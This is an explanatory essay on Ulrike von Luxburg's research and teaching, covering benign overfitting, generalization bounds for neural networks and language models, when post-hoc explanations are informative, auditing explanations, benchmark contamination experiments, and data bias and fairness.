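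They extend the result to neural networks with the *neural tangent kernel*, which describes how extremely wide networks behave during training. With the common ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, infinitely wide networks do not overfit benignly in fixed dimension. Adding small, rapid fluctuations to the activation function produces the missing spikes. In experiments on low-dimensional data, networks modified this way overfitted but still generalized well.

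This shows that a network can interpolate noise harmlessly even when the data are not high-dimensional. It is weaker evidence about ordinary networks, because they have finite width and no added fluctuations, and their training can differ a lot from what the neural tangent kernel describes.

The spikes also make predictions unstable in a way that an average error rate doesn't capture, because a tiny change to an input near a training point can change the prediction completely. Von Luxburg's 2022 slides discuss a theorem by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke about avoiding this. Under mild conditions on the data, a function with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions with error below the noise level must somewhere have a slope of at least about √(nd/p). With 10,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, 10,000 parameters could be enough to interpolate, but the slope would be at least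 about 32. A slope of about 1 would require at least about 10 million parameters. She takes this as a possible reason why large models are necessary and not merely workable. But the theorem gives only a lower bound on the slope, so adding parameters doesn't guarantee a smooth fit. *Mind the spikes* shows that when the dimension is low and fixed, a function that fits noisy data this closely can't be both smooth and consistent.

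### The dispute over bounds for neural networks

These results explain how particular methods can generalize, but they do not bound the risk of a given network. Researchers disagree about whether the classical approach can still provide such a bound. An obvious fix is to prove uniform convergence only for the functions that training produces.

Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 that even this can fail. In one of their examples, a few coordinates of each input determine its label and a great many others are noise. Gradient descent learns the useful coordinates, but it also stores the noise of every training example in its weights. Fresh noise is nearly perpendicular to the stored noise, so the classifier does well on new inputs. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example gives a sample that was just as likely to occur, but the classifier gets all of it wrong.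 A uniform bound has to cover this combination of sample and classifier, so it must allow a gap of almost 100 percentage points between training and test error, even though the test error is tiny.

Von Luxburg's slides present a related result and a possible solution, both from a 2020 paper by Lijia Zhou, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro. In the setting they study, uniform convergence fails over all functions of small norm, but it can hold over those that also interpolate the sample. This condition excludes the pairing of classifier and reversed sample in Nagarajan and Kolter's example, because the classifier does not fit that sample.

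Michael Gastpar and colleagues proved a broader limit in 2024. When models have far more parameters than training examples, no bound computed from only the training data and the learned classifier can be tight, meaning close to the true risk, for all learning algorithms and all distributions. If an algorithm learns some kinds of distributions well, even a bound that takes the algorithm into account cannot be tight on every distribution.

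Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in 2025 that deep learning is less mysterious than all this suggests, and that PAC-Bayesian bounds and their relatives can account for it. In such a bound, a rule that takes b bits to write down can get a weight of 2⁻ᵇ, which favors simple rules. For 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the earlier PAC-Bayesian formula then yields:

| What the developers write down | Bits | Margin added to the training error |
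|---|---|---|
| All 1.6 million weights, at 32 bits each | 51 million | about 1,900 points |
| The shortest description of a network that fits 50,000 random labels in ten classes | about 166,000 or more | at least 107 points |
| A network compressed to 10,000 bits | 10,000 | about 26 points |

The middle row shows how this approach applies to the random-label experiment. A network that reproduces random labels has to contain the information in those labels, so nobody can compress it enough for a useful bound. A network trained on correct labels may compress much further. This bound can therefore distinguish the two cases, unlike a bound for the whole class.

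Sanae Lotfi, Wilson and colleagues used compression in 2024 to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. These bounds treated whole documents as independent examples, and compressing the models enough to obtain them made the models' generated text worse. A later version based on individual tokens gives non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

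Those bounds limit a compressed model's error in predicting the next token of text like the training data. In the token-based version, the contexts are those in the training data, and only the next token counts as new. A low error doesn't guarantee true answers or safe behavior, and it is only weak evidence of how well the model predicts text from a different source.

Gastpar's theorem and Wilson's argument are compatible. The theorem rules out only bounds that are tight everywhere, and a PAC-Bayesian bound holds for every distribution but is tight only where short descriptions fit the data well. The disagreement is mostly over what counts as an explanation. A compression bound certifies that a particular network generalizes if it compresses, but doesn't explain why gradient descent finds compressible networks on real data. Work on implicit regularization seems more promising for that question.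 In her slides, von Luxburg calls for "other tools" to explain deep networks, but she also allows that researchers may need to apply the standard theory more carefully.

### What von Luxburg now teaches

Her courses show how her emphasis has changed. The 2022 slides keep the classical theory from the 2020 course and follow it with 37 slides on modern results, starting with a unit called "What is wrong with classic learning theory?" (Her Hamburg colloquium of January 2021 may have covered similar ground, but Crossmodal Learning's *Colloquium* (2021) gives only its title, *Theory of Machine Learning*.)

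She substantially revised the course for 2026. The University of Tübingen lists units on stability, regularization and aggregation after the unit on bounding the function class. A learning algorithm is *stable* if replacing one training example changes its output only slightly. Bounds based on stability depend on the algorithm as well as the function class, and the random-label experiment is a reason to look for bounds of this kind.

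In 2022 "Data and measurement" was a subsection of the chapter on fairness, but in 2026 data, measurement and validity form a separate unit before the one on interpolation. This suggests that von Luxburg now treats the origin and meaning of the data as part of the core theory, and not only as a concern for applications with social consequences. The change fits the purpose she gives for her research, where "understanding implicit biases and assumptions of machine learning algorithms" comes before guarantees and proofs of failure. She adds that her group currently asks these questions mainly about explainable machine learning.

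## Theory applied to explanations, audits and tests of deployed systems

When a bank rejects a loan application based on a learned model's prediction, a second algorithm can produce a *post-hoc explanation* of that decision. It might list the features that mattered most, or describe a change that would have led to approval. These algorithms are popular because most of them work with any model, so the bank doesn't have to use a simpler, less accurate one. But guarantees for them exist only in simple cases. For example, Garreau and von Luxburg showed in 2020 that LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions around one input, recovers the weights of a linear model. This adds little for anyone who has the linear model, since they can read off its weights directly.

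In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025), Günther, Szabados, von Luxburg and two co-authors doubt that better algorithms will close this gap. They conjecture that a model with useful explanations of this kind for every input must be simple, and they prove a first version of the conjecture.

### When an explanation is informative

The proof needs a definition of "useful". Suppose the applicant knows only that the bank's model f belongs to some function class F, such as all decision trees with at most three questions in a row. Once she hears the decision on her case, she can discard every function that would have decided differently. Call the remaining set F_predict. The explanation may let her discard more, namely every function that would have received a different explanation. Call what is left now F_explain. The explanation is *informative* if

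Rad(F_explain) < Rad(F_predict),

where Rad is the Rademacher complexity from the 2008 overview. In other words, the functions still in play must be worse at matching random labels than they were before.

The applicant must be able to do more than discard some functions. For example, a decision tree's output is constant except at its boundaries, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. If the slope at her data point is zero, she can conclude only that no boundary runs exactly through that point. The remaining trees can match random labels as well as before.

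The new definition excludes explanations that only repeat the decision, as well as reasons the bank invents without consulting the model. Researchers often ask instead that an explanation be *faithful*, meaning roughly that it reflects the model. An explanation that repeats the decision is perfectly faithful, but the applicant learns nothing from it.

A model f with one input between 0 and 1 and an output between −1 and 1 shows how the proofs work. A reader learns that f(0.5) = 0.3 and that the slope there is 2. If she knows only that f is differentiable, the slope doesn't help her predict f(0.6), or even f(0.5001). Any differentiable function with the value 0.3 at 0.5 can be given a slope of 2 there by bending it only within an interval less than a millionth wide. Rademacher complexity depends on the functions' values at n randomly drawn inputs. These almost surely miss 0.5, so a narrow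 enough bend avoids them all. The explanation therefore doesn't change how well the functions can match random labels.

Now suppose the output can be any number, and she knows instead that the slope is always between -3 and 3 and changes by at most 1 over any distance of 0.1.

| | Knowing f(0.5) = 0.3 | Knowing also that the slope is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f(0.6) lies between | 0 and 0.6 | 0.45 and 0.55 |
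| f(0.9) lies between | −0.9 and 1.5 | 0.3 and 1.45 |

The explanation is now informative, although it is less informative far from 0.5. Limiting only the slope would not be enough, because the function could still switch to a slope of 2 and back within a tiny interval.

### Gradients, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

With many inputs, the slopes in all directions form the *gradient*, which several popular methods use. Günther and colleagues also study three other kinds of explanation.

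*SHAP* gives each of the applicant's features a share of the difference between her score and the average score. To do so, it fixes some features at her values, averages the score over the rest, and records how the average changes when it fixes one more. An *anchor* is a rule such as "income below €2,000 and more than two open loans", together with its precision, the share of people fitting the rule who get the same decision as she did. A *counterfactual* is a similar case with the opposite decision. Günther and colleagues call the closest such case a strong counterfactual and any such case a weak one.

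| Explanation | Not informative if f may be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | slope and curvature have known limits |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with precision 100% | | f is a decision tree of any depth |
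| Weak counterfactual | any differentiable function, or a tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Strong counterfactual | | f is any differentiable function, or a tree of any depth |

The result on SHAP is the least obvious, because SHAP takes in the model's behavior over much of the input space. But with 10 features, the applicant receives 10 numbers that depend on 1,023 unknown averages. Apart from the overall average, each covers only people who exactly match her on at least one feature. If the features are continuous, randomly drawn people almost surely match her on none. A deep tree can put each of these people in a separate tiny cell with any label and still produce the required SHAP scores through its behavior elsewhere. The same argument works for sums of one-feature functions, if each function can be a deep tree, even though SHAP recovers each feature's contribution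 exactly in such models.

For shallow trees, a counting argument shows why a weak counterfactual is informative. A tree of depth three has at most eight cells. The applicant's decision occupies one, which leaves seven for fitting random labels. The counterfactual has the opposite label, so it needs another cell, which leaves six.

Perfect anchors and strong counterfactuals work even for very rich classes because they fix the model's decision throughout a region, so the paper's title is a little broader than its theorems. This exception has limited practical use because counterfactual algorithms search heuristically and can't guarantee that they have found the closest case.

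Günther and colleagues propose two remedies. The bank could disclose properties of its model, such as limits on slope and curvature, or certify that the explanation changes only slowly within a stated distance of the applicant's data. When the explanation is a gradient, this certificate makes it informative even if the reader knows only a limit on the slope.

### Helpful explanations that fail the test

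A bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if her monthly income were €200 higher. This weak counterfactual is uninformative for a rich function class, but she can act on it if the bank keeps its model. Günther and colleagues address a similar objection, that a local explanation need only account for one decision. They answer that nobody can formally judge explanations in isolation, and that explanation algorithms themselves probe the model at other points. This is a good answer for someone who wants to know whether the model discriminates, but it is less convincing for an applicant who only wants the loan.

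The definition has a related weakness when applied to anchors. If an anchor has a precision of 99%, a random person who fits the rule has a 99% chance of getting the same decision, which is useful to know. Rademacher complexity doesn't reflect this, because a deep tree can still fit random labels by placing its 1% of exceptions where they are needed.

The bank might also object that its model has no millionth-wide bends. Günther and colleagues mention accurate image classifiers with low curvature, so real models may well be simpler than the worst case. But the applicant can't know this about the bank's model unless someone tells her, so the objection supports disclosure. She would also need to know how low the curvature is. Under the framework, any drop in complexity counts as informative, however small, and there is not yet a measure of how much a reader learns.

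The theorems concern explanations of single decisions, mainly on tabular data. The mathematics also covers images, but Günther and colleagues leave its practical implications for images to later work. The theorems do not address models designed to be understandable from the start, or mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks work internally.

### Audits from outside

A certificate is useful only if others can check it, and a bank has reasons to prefer explanations that make it look good. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask how many cases an outsider must see to check the explanations. The auditor could be a regulator, or a group of customers who pool their letters from the bank. The auditor has the data of n randomly drawn applicants, with the decision and explanation for each, but cannot submit invented applicants or inspect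 the model.

Each explanation consists of a region around the applicant and a simple rule that should match the model there. Anchors, LIME and gradients fit this format, but SHAP does not, because its scores don't correspond to a clear region. An explanation counts as bad if its rule disagrees with the model for at least a fraction γ of the people in its region. The auditor wants to estimate the fraction of bad explanations.

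To check one explanation, the auditor needs other applicants from the same region. Let λ be the probability that a random applicant falls into the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a method that splits the applicants into two groups and uses one to check the explanations of the other. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs at most about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

applicants, where ε₁ is the relative tolerance on the threshold γ and ε₂ the tolerance on the estimated share. Set γ and both tolerances to 10%. If every region contains at least 1% of applicants, about a million cases are enough. If the smallest contains one applicant in a million, the formula gives ten billion, more than the number of people alive.

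Every auditing method fails with probability at least one third on some model and set of explanations, unless the number of applicants grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. An auditor cannot in general avoid this by combining weak evidence from many regions that contain a few people each, because the proof uses a family of models constructed so that a few people per region provide no evidence about which model the bank uses. This is again a worst case, and some banks' explanations may be easier to check.

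How small the regions are depends on the dimension. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres of almost equal radius, and the model separates the middle sphere from the other two. An explanation of the decision at a point on the outer sphere consists of a ball and a linear rule that applies inside it. In a large ball, the spheres curve too much for a flat boundary to follow. Either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most a share 3^(1−d) of all data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that share is less than one in a billion.

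Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg don't measure the regions for real images, but infer that they are small from how closely published explanations follow a single picture. They think anchors can be audited on tables with few features, where the algorithm looks for large regions. In other cases, they think the only way forward is to give auditors more access, perhaps to the model's parameters or training data, and they leave open how much access is enough. Passing the audit would be a minimum requirement, since an explanation can match the model and still mislead.

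An outside auditor can't confirm that an anchor is perfect, even if its region is large. If 1,000 random people fit the rule and all get the same decision, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the precision is at least 99.7%. The bank would have to use its knowledge of the model to guarantee the rest.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the duty falls on the organization that uses the system, here the bank. Günther and colleagues "find it hard to imagine" that current local post-hoc explanations satisfy the law without additional information. This is a legal judgment rather than a theorem. They acknowledge a debate over how to interpret such rights, and a court could require less than their definition does. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI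 has been published*, a July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and essential services to December 2, 2027. The remaining provisions that the amendment did not postpone began to apply on August 2, 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but it is unclear whether Article 86 is among them.

### Test sets and leaked questions

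An error rate is easier to guarantee than an explanation. As with the spam filter, testing on 10,000 fresh cases gives a margin of 1.4 percentage points, however large the finished model is. This margin holds only if the cases weren't used to train or choose the model. If the bank tries 1,000 versions of the model on them and reports the best result, the margin grows to 2.3 points. If the cases were in the training data, the bound doesn't apply.

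This is a serious problem for language models, because developers train them on text from the internet, where many test questions circulate. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, including von Luxburg, measured the effect in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). They trained models from scratch on text in which they had deliberately inserted questions from seven common benchmarks at random places, each between 4 and 144 times. They kept out another 10,000 questions for comparison. Before inserting any questions, they filtered the benchmarks, because all of them contained near-duplicates or questions that gave away the answers to others.

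The models in this table each saw about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla after the model that made it popular:

| Parameters | Correct, never inserted | Inserted 4 times | Inserted 12 times | Inserted 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

Bordt and colleagues estimate from the 774-million-parameter model that even a single exposure could add up to 3 points. Ten thousand questions, each inserted once, make up only about 0.003% of that model's training text.

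More training on new text reduces the effect. When questions were repeated 12 times, the smallest model gained 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount of text, but had no detectable advantage at 15 times the Chinchilla amount. In another run, the researchers inserted all the questions during one early stretch of training, then continued with clean text. After five times the Chinchilla amount of further training, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on new ones. When they instead recycled the same 100 million tokens, some of the advantage remained. Repetitions spread evenly over training had a stronger effect than repetitions bunched near the end.

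They repeated the test on OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, starting from a partly trained version. Four exposures raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. The gain was no longer significant on two of the four benchmarks and was about 2 points on the other two.

Part of the reason is *weight decay*, a standard setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every training step. If each step shrinks them by 0.003%, an early update retains only about 5% of its size after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot faster than this calculation suggests. Bordt and colleagues used the calculation to estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end of training, and Meta's Llama 3 405B the first 10%. They call this analysis heuristic because early data can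 also influence the course of later training.

Forgetting gives an empirical reason to think that the influence of leaked test questions has become negligible, but it doesn't restore the mathematical guarantee, which requires questions that had no influence on the model. Forgetting also depends on when the leak happened and how much new text followed, and outsiders rarely know either. The experiments cover only initial training, so they don't show what happens when questions leak during fine-tuning. Bordt and colleagues warn against applying the result to privacy, since a model may retain a unique string, such as a person's phone number, for longer than a benchmark question.

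### Data from somewhere else

Even a clean test measures performance only on the kind of data it contains. In *Ethik und KI* (2021), von Luxburg told the German Ethics Council that machine learning often uses data that nobody collected for the purpose. Her example in the edited transcript, Deutscher Ethikrat's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mensch-Maschine-Schnittstellen* (2021), is a company that trains face recognition on pictures downloaded from the internet, which were not collected to be representative. If most of the pictures show white people, the system will work less well for Black people, and a test set from the same source will understate the problem.

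Her second example was an employment office that considered sorting unemployed people by how easy they would be to place in jobs. In the past, women more often worked part-time and migrants more often held low-skilled jobs, and a model trained on those records would reproduce these patterns. Even with accurate records and an untouched test set, a low error rate would be a poor reason to use the system. Von Luxburg told the council that developers can sometimes correct part of such a bias, but that no technical method prevents it automatically and no AI system is neutral.

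She also told the council that many sensible definitions of fairness provably exclude one another. Suppose 80% of applicants in one group would repay a loan and 50% in another. A perfect model approves exactly those who would repay, so its error rate is zero in both groups, but its approval rates differ. To equalize the approval rates, the bank must reject some people who would repay or lend to some who would not. Her slides add that fairness always reduces accuracy, which is slightly overstated, since the perfect model has equal error rates without any loss of accuracy. In 2026 von Luxburg included fairness in the unit on machine learning and society, and the lecture ended with a part on law.

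In 2021, before either of the papers on explanations, she said that explanations simplify, add their own bias and can be manipulated. She said they can support a decision at best, but "we cannot rely on them". More generally, she told the council that some ethically desirable properties are impossible in principle, not just out of reach for now. She therefore asked for a debate about where AI makes sense under these limits, and for regulation and much more transparency from the companies and public bodies that use it.
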